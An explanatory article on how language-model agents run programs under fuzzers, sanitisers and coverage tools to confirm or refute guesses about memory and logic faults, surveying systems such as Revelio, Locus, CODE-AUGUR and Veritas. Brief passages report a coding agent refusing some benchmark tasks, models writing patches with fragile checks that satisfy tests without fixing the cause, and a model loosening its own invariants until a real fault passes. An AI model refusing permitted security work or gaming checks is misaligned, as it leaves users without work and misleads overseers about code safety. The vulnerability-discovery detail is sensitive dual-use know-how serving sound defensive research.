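# How language models use program execution to test and revise hypotheses in program analysis

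## What it means to test a model's guess by running the program

Program analysis is the study of what a computer program does when it runs, especially when it does something its author did not intend. Analysts can read the program and reason about it, or they can run it and observe what happens. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from large amounts of text, including source code, to produce plausible text in reply to a request. Given a program to read, it will often name a line and explain how that line could fail. The explanation may be correct, or it may convincingly describe a failure that cannot happen because another part of the program prevents it. Running the program can often show which is true, and since 2023 researchers have built many systems that run the program, return the result to the model and let it try again.

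### Programs, inputs and oracles

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python. A compiler translates C source code into a compiled program, the machine instructions that a processor carries out. Compilation determines details that the source leaves open, such as which data sit next to each other in memory. This is one reason a careful reader of the source can still be wrong about what the program does when it runs.

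A test input is the data a tester gives a program for one run, such as a file or a line of text. Often the code of interest is a library function that cannot run by itself, so the tester writes a harness, a small program that passes the test input to that function. For *libFuzzer*, a testing tool from the open-source compiler project LLVM, the harness is a single function that accepts an array of bytes. It must handle empty and malformed arrays, and it should do the same thing every time it gets the same bytes. An input that triggers a particular fault is called a reproducing input. Security researchers also call it a proof of concept or proof of vulnerability.

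The most obvious sign of a fault is a crash, in which the program stops abnormally, usually because the operating system ends it after an illegal memory access. Many faults do not cause a crash. A C program may read beyond the end of an array and continue with whatever wrong value it finds there. A sanitiser is a set of checks, compiled into the program, that detect such errors, stop the run and print a report. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* catches reads and writes outside an array, the use of memory that the program has already released, and several related errors, but it roughly doubles the running time. It is designed to stop at the first error because a bad memory access leaves the program in an inconsistent state, which could make any later report misleading.

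Coverage records which functions, lines or branches a run executed, where a branch is one side of a yes-or-no condition. LLVM's *Source-based Code Coverage* shows how often each condition in the program was true and how often it was false, so a tester can tell whether a run reached a given condition and which way it went.

Testing a guess also requires an oracle, which determines whether a run shows the fault. The oracle can be based on a crash, a sanitiser report or a failed test, in which the output differs from what the tester expected. Li, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation*, define the oracle as a function *O*(*P*, *V*, *H*, *I*) of a program *P*, a reported fault *V*, a harness *H* and an input *I*. The reported fault consists of a location in the code and an expected effect, and the function returns either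 success or failure. For success, the run must reach the location and then produce the effect, because many inputs reach the location without causing harm.

A fuzzer tests a program automatically by running it on a great many generated inputs and keeping those that reach new code or crash it. LLVM's documentation for libFuzzer includes a toy program that checks its input for the characters "HI!", one at a time, and crashes if it finds all three. Random three-byte guesses would succeed about once in 17 million attempts. Tracking coverage makes the search far shorter, because each correct character reaches a new branch and the fuzzer saves the input that reached it. In the printed log, the coverage count rises four times within the first 1,696 runs, and then the program crashes.

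A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it executes the commands it writes and adds the output to the text from which the model continues. This software is called the scaffold, and it manages the model's tools, context and permissions (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Test*). Many developers, and *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026), call the scaffold a "harness", but testers use that word for something different, a tool that feeds inputs to code.

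### Answering once and answering in a loop

In open-loop generation, the model answers from the text alone. It may read the source, reason at length and write an input that ought to trigger a fault, but it receives no result from running the program on that input. The term comes from control engineering, where an open-loop heater runs for a fixed time whatever the temperature, while a thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heat. Shi and colleagues compare the open-loop task to executing the program mentally from its source. In an execution feedback loop, the model proposes an answer, the program runs, and the result goes back to the model, which tries again until it succeeds or reaches a set limit.

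Each turn of the loop begins with a claim, which is a hypothesis about the program that a run can refute, such as "a date with month 13 makes this line read outside its table" rather than "this parser looks unsafe." The model supplies an input along with the claim, and the scaffold uses the harness to run the compiled program on that input.

The run then produces an observation, which includes the oracle's verdict and any other output, such as printed text, an error message or coverage. The designer of the scaffold decides how much of it reaches the model. Li and colleagues built a system, DrillAgent, that compiles the program twice, once to record coverage, which shows how far an input got, and once with a sanitiser, which shows whether the input broke a memory rule. While the model is still searching for a way to the suspect code, DrillAgent adds a coarse, function-by-function coverage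 summary to the model's context after each run, and the model can request line-by-line detail where needed.

In the revision the model sets the observation against what it expected and changes something. It can change the input and keep the claim, or it can change or drop the claim itself. (A scaffold can also leave revision out and simply ask the original question again without showing the failed attempt, which is blind resampling.)

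The last component is the stopping rule, which ends the loop when it succeeds or reaches a set limit. DrillAgent has a fixed number of rounds in each phase and a nominal budget of $1.50 per task. It always completes at least one full cycle of generating and checking an input, so the average cost over 190 tasks was $1.79. If the loop stops because it reaches its budget, the claim remains unresolved. When there are billions of possible inputs, the model's failure to find one that reproduces the problem is weak evidence that none exists.

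It also matters who supplies the oracle. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, has one setting in which the agent must build and rely on its own checks, and another in which it also receives detailed results from a hidden set of tests. An agent that succeeds only with the hidden results can repair an error once it is pointed out, but we don't know whether the agent could have detected the error itself.

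### A date with month 13

The C function below takes a date as nine digits. The first eight are the year, month and day. The ninth is a check digit, equal to the last digit of the sum of the other eight. The function returns the number of days in the month.

```c
int days_in[12] = {31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30,
                   31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31};

int days_for(const char *s) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
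        sum += s[i] - '0';
    if (sum % 10 != s[8] - '0')
        return -1;
    int month = (s[4] - '0') * 10 + (s[5] - '0');
    return days_in[month - 1];
}
```

Arrays in C count from 0, so January is entry 0 and December entry 11. Month 13 asks for entry 12, which does not exist, and nothing in the function compares the month with 12. (Month 00 goes wrong too, at the other end of the table.)

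Suppose a model reads this function and guesses that month 13 makes the last line read past the table. To reproduce the bug, it offers the input 202413010, which is 20241301 followed by the check digit 0. At this point, an open-loop model and a model in a feedback loop both have only the source text and a guess. The open-loop model submits its answer now, so it never learns whether the input works. An examiner who graded only the guess about month 13 would mark the answer correct, but one who ran the input would mark it wrong.

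In the feedback loop, the program runs and the function returns −1. This could mean that the function does check the month, so the guess is false, or that the input failed for an unrelated reason. Coverage shows which happened. The addition inside the `for` loop ran eight times, once per digit. The comparison with the check digit was true once, meaning that the digits did not match, and never false. The last two lines, which compute the month and look it up, never ran. So the run stopped at the check-digit test, and the claim is as plausible as it was before. The open-loop model has none of this information, so it cannot tell that its suspicion is sound but its input is useless.

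The model therefore keeps the claim and corrects the input. The digits 2, 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 0 and 1 add up to 13, so the check digit must be 3.

On 202413013 the comparison passes, the month becomes 13, and the sanitiser stops the program when the last line tries to read entry 12. A report of the kind LLVM documents gives the type of error, the size of the read (four bytes), the function and line, and the position of the bad address relative to the nearest known block of memory, here directly after the 48 bytes of the table. The location and effect both match the claim, so the oracle returns success and the loop ends after two runs with an input that anyone can use to reproduce the error. If the open-loop model had happened to write 3 at first, it would have submitted the same nine digits without a run to confirm that they worked.

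The sanitiser was needed to detect the read past the end of the table. Without it, the function would probably have returned whatever number lay after the table and not crashed, so the return value would not have revealed the error. Coverage would not have revealed it either, because the harmless input 202405014, which is 1 May 2024 with its correct check digit, executes the same lines and takes the same branches as 202413013.

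The loop is just as useful when the guess is false. If a second function, in a file the model had not read, rejected any month above 12 before the date reached `days_for`, both inputs would be rejected and coverage would show that `days_for` never ran. The model in the loop would then have good reason to look for the caller and drop the claim. An open-loop model would have reported a fault that no user's date can trigger.

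On a function this short, a careful model could do the sum in advance and skip the first run. Real programs have harder versions of the check digit. PNG image files carry a 32-bit checksum on every chunk, and a random change to the data passes such a check about once in four billion tries. LLVM advises people who fuzz such code to compile a special version with the checksum test switched off. Li and colleagues count checksums among the constraints on which fuzzers waste much of their effort, and they think language models could help because a model can read the code and infer the rule the input must satisfy. DrillAgent's model writes a short Python script to assemble the bytes of a structured file instead of typing them out itself.

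### Where the loop comes from

Fuzzing began without feedback. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX, after storm noise on a dial-up line produced stray characters that crashed ordinary programs. About a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or hung on each version that they tested in full. Their oracle detected only crashes and hangs, so a program that printed nonsense and exited normally passed.

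With coverage feedback, the results of each run guide the choice of later inputs. Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, in 2013. AFL's *The afl-fuzz approach* outlines the method. The tool takes a file from a queue, alters it repeatedly, and adds an altered file to the queue if the run made a jump between parts of the program that no earlier run had made. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a design document inherited from AFL, reports an early controlled comparison of fuzzing with and without feedback. The test used GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to files, and started from a dummy text file that reached 156 blocks of code. Blind fuzzing, repeated for about as many cycles as the guided runs, reached 228 blocks. AFL with its full feedback reached 1,765 and built a valid list of four changes out of the dummy text. This comparison covers only one program and was run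 by the tool's own developer. In a separate experiment, with random edits switched off and a valid list of changes as the starting file, the gap was much smaller, with blind fuzzing reaching 1,101 blocks and fuzzing with feedback reaching 1,452. These results suggest that feedback helps most when the starting input is poor.

Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification, developed their own loop several years before AFL. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), a programmer writes a partial program with holes, and a solver fills them. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives the full procedure, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The solver proposes a filling that works on the few inputs collected so far, starting with a single random one. A separate checker then looks for any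 input, within a set size, on which the completed program misbehaves. If it finds one, that input joins the collection and the solver tries again. For a version of the AES encryption cipher, the procedure found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after 600 candidates. Every new candidate must work on all the counterexamples collected so far, so the solver cannot repeat an earlier error, whereas a language model can make the same mistake again even with the failed attempt in its prompt.

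In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a handful of worked examples to get a model to write a program, examine what it did, comment on the code and revise it until the feedback indicated that the program was correct or the turns ran out. Where the task came with unit tests, which are small checks of a program's output on given inputs, accuracy rose by up to 12%. On database queries, the model saw the table its query returned but had no test of whether the table was right, and accuracy rose by 2–3%. The tasks differ in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much the tests helped. The method also matched or beat baselines that generated more than ten times as many candidate programs. In the "execution trace" variant, the model wrote the trace itself, line by line, from the source code without running the program, so this variant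 is a form of open-loop reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' model was debugging code it had just written. Li and colleagues describe the search for a reproducing input as a cycle of hypothesis, verification and refinement. In that cycle, the model tests someone else's program, which it leaves unchanged, and revises its input and its account of what the program does.

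## Turning a suspicion into a claim that a run can refute

An oracle needs a specific failure to check for before it can judge a run. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a fault report supplied this in advance. A model reading unfamiliar code has no such report, and its first hypothesis may be no more specific than "this function looks unsafe". No run can refute that. Even if `days_for`, the date function with the unchecked month, handled ten thousand dates without harm, it would look as unsafe as before.

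To make the suspicion testable, the model has to name a place, here the last line of `days_for`, and a condition that makes it dangerous, such as a month above 12. It also needs a route by which data from outside the program can cause that condition, here a nine-digit string with a correct check digit, and an observable effect, such as a sanitiser report of a read past the end of the table. If the effect doesn't appear, a tester can then tell whether the run never reached the place, reached it without the condition, or met the condition without producing the effect.

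How much a single run can settle depends on how the claim is worded. One run can prove that some input makes the line read outside its table, but runs that stay inside the table never disprove it. If the claim is instead that the month is always between 1 and 12 when the program reaches the line, one run can refute it, but no number of runs can prove it. Researchers have built systems on both kinds of claim, and the choice affects which mistakes go unnoticed.

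### Writing down a suspected fault

*REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches C and C++ projects for memory errors and treats everything the model first writes as a guess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, reads each source file several times under different instructions. For example, one reading looks at how the file's features interact, and another looks for arguments that the code never checks. Each guess becomes a record with 14 fields, most of which correspond to the four parts of a testable claim.

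| Part of the claim | For `days_for` | Fields in a Revelio record |
|---|---|---|
| Place | the last line of the function | file, function, code references |
| Condition | the month is above 12 | description of the suspected cause |
| Route | a nine-digit date with a correct check digit | whether outside input reaches the fault; candidate harnesses |
| Effect | a read past the end of the table | type of memory error; sanitiser that should report it |

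Revelio also uses other fields, such as severity and the model's confidence, to help decide which claims to spend money on first. A filter drops claims that have no route, such as a crash that occurs only when another programmer breaks a function's documented rules when calling it. To find a harness, Revelio looks for existing test programs whose compiled code contains the named function.

In the benchmark runs, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the five highest-ranked records and had five attempts at each. It reads the harness, writes a Python script that produces an input, and sees the sanitiser's output if the input fails. When it submits a successful input, the scaffold reruns the program in a fresh process and checks the sanitiser report itself, so the model cannot succeed by misreading a log or pointing to an old crash.

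Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven projects that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, had tested for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown memory faults for about $300, in roughly an hour per project, and maintainers fixed ten of them within about two weeks. One of the repaired faults had been in the OpenEXR image library for ten years. The code read a length field without checking that the data was long enough to contain one. Large libraries contain many harmless lines that look like this, so a tool that only flags unchecked reads would report the real fault among many false alarms. A fuzzer would have trouble triggering the fault because its inputs must first pass several layers of format checks.

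On 100 projects from CyberGym, a benchmark of known faults, Revelio found 69% of the faults. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found 53% using the larger Opus 4.7, with Opus 4.6 replacing it on tasks it refused. Hou and colleagues told every system which file held the fault, and they acknowledge that the result does not show how Revelio would perform on a whole project. None of Revelio's 175 reports was a false alarm, compared with 49% of Claude Code's. This difference is partly due to the design, since Revelio reports only faults it has reproduced and any report without a working input counted as a false alarm.

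They also tested whether instructing a model to work this way was enough. On ten projects, Sonnet 4.6 given the two-stage plan as a written instruction found 7 or 11 faults, depending on the prompt, and 22% or 31% of its reports were false. When the scaffold enforced the plan, the same model found 14 faults with no false reports.

### Conditions on the way to a fault

Revelio's claim gives a searcher little to measure progress by until the fault occurs. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write intermediate conditions that any run must meet on its way to the fault, and leaves the search to a fuzzer. It takes the source code and a target condition at the suspect line that is true exactly when the fault occurs. It returns the program with a few added checks, each of which ends the run at once if its condition fails. Because each check is also a new branch, a fuzzer that tracks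 coverage will keep the inputs that pass it.

In `days_for`, the target would be an index outside the table. It is useful to check at the top of the function that the fifth and sixth characters do not form a number from 1 to 12. A date with a valid month cannot cause the fault, so the run can stop there. The check also leads the fuzzer to keep a date with month 13 even when the check digit is wrong, so it then has to find only that digit, the ninth character.

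Such a condition is a claim that every run that reaches the fault satisfies it, so one counterexample refutes it. Suppose the model had written "the month is above 12" instead. A month of 00 also causes a read outside the table, but the extra check would discard every input with that month. Locus searches for counterexamples by symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to work out whether any value could lead down a given path. The solver looks for a path on which the condition is false and the fault still happens. If it finds one, the model has to rewrite the condition.

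Much of the gain comes from moving a condition to an earlier point in the program. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2013 overflow in libpng, a library for PNG images, that only images with a colour palette can trigger. Locus first put its check beside the faulty function, where an existing test made it redundant. After two revisions, Locus had moved the check to the point where the program starts processing the image data, because the PNG specification requires the palette to come before that data. The three added lines made AFLGo, a fuzzer that targets chosen locations, reach the fault eight times faster.

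Across eight fuzzers and the known faults in Magma, a fuzzing benchmark, the average speedup was 41.6-fold, and model fees were $0.72 per target. A few targets account for much of that average. SelectFuzz gained the most, becoming 214 times faster on average, but the median of its 21 speedup ratios is 2.9, and it became slower on one target. On three programs outside the benchmark, AFL++ with the extra conditions found seven new bugs within 24 hours each (the paper's abstract counts eight). Without the conditions, it found two of the seven in the same time.

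Zhu and colleagues also switched off the search for counterexamples and let the model place its conditions unchecked. AFL++ was then slower on four of five targets than it had been with no help. On one of them, it ran for 24 hours without finding a fault that it had previously found in 15. With the search on, it was faster on all five.

### Testing the verdict that code is safe

Revelio and Locus both use their runs to test code that somebody already suspects. If a model reads `days_for`, assumes that every caller has checked the month and moves on, nothing will test that assumption. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, June 2026), a paper on inferring security specifications, has the model write the assumption into the program.

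The model begins by drawing up a threat model, a short document that lists what an attacker controls and which data matter for security. It then works through the code. Where it suspects a fault, it flags the place for confirmation. Where it judges the code safe, it has to state the invariant behind that judgement, meaning a condition that always holds at that point in the program. It adds the invariant to the source as an assertion, a statement that stops the program when its condition is false. For `days_for` the assertion would be a single line before the lookup:

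```c
assert(month >= 1 && month <= 12);
```

A fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate the assertion. Its feedback includes coverage, whether a run reached the assertion and, for some numerical comparisons, how close the values came to violating it. After a violation, the model examines the program state and decides whether the program has a fault or the invariant was too strict and needs rewriting. Luo and colleagues call this the reason-falsify-refine loop. A suspected fault goes into the final report only if an input reproduces it on the original program.

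An assertion can fail long before anything crashes. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a fault that the organisers of a US government competition planted in Little CMS, a colour-management library. The program keeps two records of how many channels a pixel has, and they must agree. A guard function seems to ensure this, but it lets one wildcard format through unchecked. The resulting mismatch does no harm until a later call, in another file, reads out of bounds because of it. If an assertion checks that the two records agree, a fuzzer can make it fail by storing the mismatch, without also having to reach the later call.

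Researchers were inferring program conditions automatically well before language models. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes Daikon, which extracts likely invariants from recorded runs, and Houdini, which filtered candidate annotations for a Java checking tool. Daikon can only generalise from what the program did in those runs. It could propose the assertion above if every recorded date had a valid month, but a language model can infer it from the size of the table, without any recorded runs.

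Luo and colleagues gave CODE-AUGUR and Claude Code the same model, Sonnet 4.6, and four hours per target. CODE-AUGUR reproduced 33 of 39 faults from the competition, and Claude Code reproduced 32. Of 24 faults disclosed in early 2026, CODE-AUGUR reproduced 8 and Claude Code 10. Writing down invariants therefore did not help with the known faults. CODE-AUGUR's advantage was in finding additional faults, 26 to Claude Code's 12 on the first benchmark and 50 to 26 on the second. The paper's headline claim that CODE-AUGUR finds 34% to 370% more bugs than its rivals depends on these additional faults. Of the 50 on the second benchmark, 37 came from four versions of one program, gpsd, which reads data from GPS receivers. The count also treated crashes in different places as different bugs, so it may include the same mistake more than once.

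Of the 117 faults that CODE-AUGUR found with Sonnet 4.6, 45 came from broken invariants, 54 from the model's ordinary reading of the code and 18 from crashes during fuzzing. An audit cost $45 on average, compared with $16 for Claude Code. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, an audit cost about $2, and 30 of 100 faults came from broken invariants. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to that model's difficulty staying focused on the long task of setting and refining invariants. Outside the benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 22 unknown vulnerabilities in seven projects, and maintainers had confirmed or fixed 16 of them when the paper appeared.

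An invariant also remains in the source after the audit ends. In gpsd, the model had written that the number of visible satellites never exceeds the capacity of the array that holds them. When someone reported an out-of-bounds read there, the maintainers limited the loop responsible. That was enough to pass a sanitiser, but the invariant still failed because about ten device drivers still copied an unchecked count from incoming packets. The maintainers limited the count in those drivers over the following four months.

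### Claims about the right answer

`days_for` returns 28 for 202402011, although February 2024 had 29 days. A memory checker would miss this error because the program breaks no memory rule, and a check that the month lies between 1 and 12 would pass. To detect it, a tester needs a claim about what the function should return.

Property-based testing checks such claims on many generated inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim as

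∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)),

which means that for every input x the function f is supposed to accept, the property P holds of the input and the output together. The test consists of a generator, which draws valid inputs, and an oracle, which checks P on each. For `days_for`, P could be that the result agrees with a trusted calendar library. Such tests are less common than tests with fixed examples, largely because people find it hard to think of good properties.

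*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, that reads a Python module and its documentation and proposes properties the code should satisfy. For example, decoding an encoded value should return the original. The agent is instructed to propose only properties supported by the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the module. It turns each property into a test for Hypothesis, a Python library that generates inputs (100 per test by default) and reduces any failing input to a small example. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the test is at fault, then either revises the test or writes a bug report with a short script that reproduces the failure. The Wald distribution has no negative values, but one of the agent's tests found that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes drew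 negative samples from it because of a rounding problem. The maintainers accepted a correction.

The agent produced 984 reports on 933 modules from 100 packages, at a total cost of $5,474. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports by hand and judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The sample also left out the fifth of reports that a model had ranked lowest, so the full set is probably somewhat worse. Ranking helped a good deal. Of the 21 reports with the top score on a later, better rubric, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. Maaz and colleagues calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. By the same arithmetic, each bug worth reporting cost about $17, excluding the cost of people's time.

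In a follow-up with newer models, Naziri and colleagues ran the agent on ten programs, most of which take text in their own language, such as the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated what others had reported independently. Of the remaining 136, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3, and have not answered the rest. The 3 rejections in 68 answers are not directly comparable to the 44% of invalid reports in the earlier review, because the follow-up counts only reports that people filed and maintainers answered, while the earlier review sampled what the agent wrote.

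### When the claim itself is wrong

A wrong claim can last a long time if no run tests it. In a later account of the project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a property test that passed at first. On reflection, the agent noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. When it removed the wrapper, the test failed, revealing a real bug. A property can also be true but too weak to expose a bug. In an example from Naziri and colleagues, a sorting function loses some elements but still passes a test that checks only their order. Similarly, checking only that `days_for` returns a number between 28 and 31 would not catch the wrong result for February.

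CODE-AUGUR keeps every invariant that its fuzzer failed to break, including any the fuzzer never reached. Locus has a similar gap because symbolic execution cannot follow every path through a long loop, and Zhu and colleagues do not guarantee that conditions passing the check are correct.

Revelio can give up on a claim that is true. On ten projects, Hou and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 write the claims and varied the model that tried to confirm them. Sonnet 4.6 obtained a sanitiser report for 53% of the claims it received, and Haiku 4.5 for 9%. Haiku wrote the claims in both cases, so its failure to confirm a claim does not show that the claim was false, and many of its unconfirmed claims needed a better attempt. Claims ranked sixth or lower got no attempt.

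The opposite error is to blame the program when the claim is wrong. Revelio largely avoids this because the rule against reading outside an array comes from the C language, and the sanitiser applies it whatever the model believes. When the model writes the rule itself, a violation shows only that the program and the rule don't match. The property-testing agent expected a Python function that computes the date of Easter to return a Sunday. For the Julian calendar, the function sometimes returned another day, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendars differ. The agent also reported that `LookupDict`, a class in the requests library, does not behave like an ordinary Python dictionary. A maintainer had already explained in 2022, in response to the same complaint, that it was never meant to. Even the February result of `days_for` is a bug only if its author meant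 the function to handle leap years.

People also find these cases hard to judge. Before discussing their verdicts, the two reviewers of the 50 reports had a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*PropGen* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model-written properties are too strict. The system operates an Android app, records what happens and writes properties from the record. Of 985 properties, 912 were valid as descriptions and 73 were not. In testing, 127 raised false alarms, more than the 73 invalid ones, so some of the valid descriptions were still too strict for the running app. One property required a note-taking app to return to its "Notes" page after the user attached a photo, but a user who had opened the note from the archive correctly returned to the archive. PropGen successfully loosened 118 of the 127, and the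 loosened photo property later revealed a real bug.

The gpsd invariant needed the same treatment. Some time after the repairs, an input pushed the satellite count above the array's capacity of 184. This time the count was right, because one make of receiver reports up to 230 satellites, so the maintainers enlarged the array.

In PropGen, a person confirms that an alarm is false before the model loosens the property. CODE-AUGUR and the property-testing agent leave that decision to the model, which may mistake a real fault for a harmless exception and loosen the rule until the fault passes. Luo and colleagues do not report how often this happened. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on CODE-AUGUR, also warns that a model that has misunderstood a component will write its misunderstanding into the source as an invariant, and that repeated refinements can use up the budget without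 producing a correct one.

In the second phase of their project, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most serious reports, which took about an hour per bug on average. They dropped any bug that at least one expert doubted, then checked the rest themselves before reporting any to the maintainers. In the first phase, each of the agent's reports had cost $5.56.

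## What a crash or sanitiser report proves, and what it misses

A sanitiser report takes less expert judgement to interpret than a failed property test, because nobody has to ask whether the rule being tested is right. The report is strong evidence, but it covers only one run of one build, and a tester still has to check whether that run shows the fault the model claimed.

### How a sanitiser detects a bad access

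AddressSanitizer keeps a map of the program's memory in which one byte describes eight bytes of memory, so a short calculation finds the entry for any address:

entry = address ÷ 8 + a fixed offset

An entry of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes. An entry of k, from 1 to 7, means it may use only the first k, and a negative entry means it may use none of them. Before each read and write, the compiler inserts a check that looks up the entry and stops the program if the access touches a forbidden byte.

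The compiler leaves a redzone, a strip of forbidden bytes, beside each array. If arrays lay side by side, a read past the end of one would land in another that the program may use, and the map would not reveal the error. When the program releases a block of memory, the sanitiser marks the block as forbidden and delays its reuse, so a later read of it also fails the check.

A month of 13 makes `days_for` try to read the four bytes directly after the table, where the redzone begins. The sanitiser's report gives the type and place of the error, the chain of function calls that led to the faulty line, and the name and size of the table. For memory that the program requested while running, it also shows which line requested it and which line, if any, released it. The report doesn't explain the mistake, so a developer has to work out that the function should have checked the month.

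AddressSanitizer rarely reports an error that did not occur. The exceptions come mostly from programs compiled only partly with its checks. When a system that relies on sanitiser reports raises a false alarm, the more likely explanation is that the crash is real but comes from a different fault than the one the system claimed, or that no user could cause it.

### From a crash to a confirmed fault

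Suppose a model claims that month 13 breaks `days_for`, and a tester writes a harness that passes the fuzzer's bytes straight to the function. The fuzzer soon tries a three-byte array. The function reads nine characters whenever it tests the check digit, so it reads past the end of the array and the sanitiser stops it. The sanitiser's report is accurate, but the error is in the loop that adds up the digits and has nothing to do with the month. If every caller in the real program ensures that a date has nine digits, no user can cause the error. A scaffold that accepted any crash would record the claim about month 13 as confirmed.

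The oracle of Li and colleagues prevents that mistake by comparing the report with the claim. How closely the two must match is a matter of judgement, because a sanitiser reports the line where the bad access happened, and the programming error may be elsewhere. The Little CMS fault, for example, began in one file and caused a bad read in another. An oracle that required the reported line to be the one containing the error would reject a valid reproducing input for that fault.

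The comparison doesn't show whether real input can cause the crash. Revelio's filter tries to judge this in advance. Chrome developers can write files that describe the code's security boundaries, and Google gives these files to the models that assess bug reports. Such a file could record that `days_for` only ever receives nine digits. The most direct test is to run the whole program and supply the input as a user would, through a file, a command or a network connection. This removes the harness as a source of error, but it makes the fault harder to reach because the input has to pass every earlier check in the program.

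A tester also needs to know whether the crash repeats. An agent that has made many attempts in one directory may have left behind a file that caused the crash, so it helps to rerun the input in a fresh process, as Revelio does. According to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, a person used to spend 5 to 30 minutes on each Chrome security report. Google's automated system now removes duplicates, reproduces the bug, assigns a severity and sends the report to the right team. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of developer hours a month.

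A fault can be real even if the crash does not repeat. The database engine SQLite contained a data race from 2010 until 2026. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordinating, so the outcome depends on timing. The testing company Antithesis quotes SQLite's developers as saying that they had never reproduced this one organically. To verify their fix, they had to add test code that forced the timing that triggers it. A scaffold that discards every crash it cannot repeat would probably discard a fault like this one.

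If a repaired version exists, the tester can run the same input on both versions. CyberGym accepts an input only if it crashes the old version and not the repaired one. This rule would also catch the mistake with the three-byte array. A repaired `days_for` that rejected months outside 1 to 12 would still crash on the short array, so the input evidently triggered a different fault.

A newly found fault has no repaired version until somebody writes one, and then the disappearance of the crash is weaker evidence. A developer could add a line to `days_for` that rejects only month 13, so that the reproducing input no longer triggers the crash but month 14 still reads outside the table. Models often write repairs like this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities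 under a range of prompts and working conditions. Few of either model's repairs were complete. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

### When only the compiled program is available

AddressSanitizer normally needs the source code because the compiler adds its checks. Many programs reach analysts only in compiled form, often with the names of functions and variables removed. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches such programs for reads and writes outside the bounds of a block of memory.

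The first step is conventional analysis, which translates the machine code into the intermediate language that LLVM's compilers use, then traces data from where the program reads input to the memory operations the data can affect. These traces contained about five functions on average. Zheng and colleagues compared this with collecting functions that call one another. Following four levels of calls included the faulty code in all 20 test cases, but it collected 409 functions on average and correctly connected the input to the fault in only 6 cases. In the other 14, the connection ran through shared memory, which a list of calls does not show.

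GPT-5.4 reads each trace one function at a time and writes a claim if the program appears to exceed a bound. On seven program versions containing nine known faults, it reduced 2,002 traces to 623 claims that still covered all nine faults. Three agents then test the claims by running the program.

The Strategist turns a claim into a plan that specifies how to supply the input, where to pause the program, which region of memory to watch and what evidence would confirm the claim. The Verifier carries out the plan by writing an input and running the program under a debugger, which can pause the program and show the contents of its memory. If the program crashes, the Verifier checks whether the location of the crash and the chain of calls match the claim. Otherwise, it runs the program under Valgrind, which checks memory accesses in a compiled program without needing its source.

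Valgrind misses some memory errors that AddressSanitizer catches. It tracks the blocks of memory that a program requests while running, but not where one fixed array ends and the next variable begins, so it would miss the read past the table in `days_for`. It also misses accesses one element past the end of an array on the stack, the memory that holds a function's temporary variables. When Valgrind reports nothing, the Verifier pauses the program at the suspect instruction and inspects the memory. This evidence is weaker than a Valgrind report because it depends on the agent having worked out the array's size correctly.

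If the evidence is still insufficient, the Explorer reruns the same input to test the same claim, but pauses the program in more places. This is useful when a failed run has several possible explanations. The Explorer might find that an earlier function rejected the input. The Strategist uses the result to write a new plan, and the cycle continues until the agents confirm the claim, rule it out or reach the limit on attempts.

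Zheng and colleagues tested Veritas on 20 known faults from ten open-source projects. They gave the other systems the source code, with one exception, and counted false alarms on the seven versions where they had checked every claim.

| System | Works from | Known faults found (of 20) | False alarms (seven versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ with sanitisers | source | 2 | 0 |
| RepoAudit, a code-auditing agent | source | 6 | 21 |
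| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | source | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Code | source | 7 | 186 |
| Claude Code with instructions for code review | source | 5 | 77 |
| Claude Code with tools for compiled programs | compiled program | 5 | 10 |
| Veritas | compiled program | 18 | 0 |

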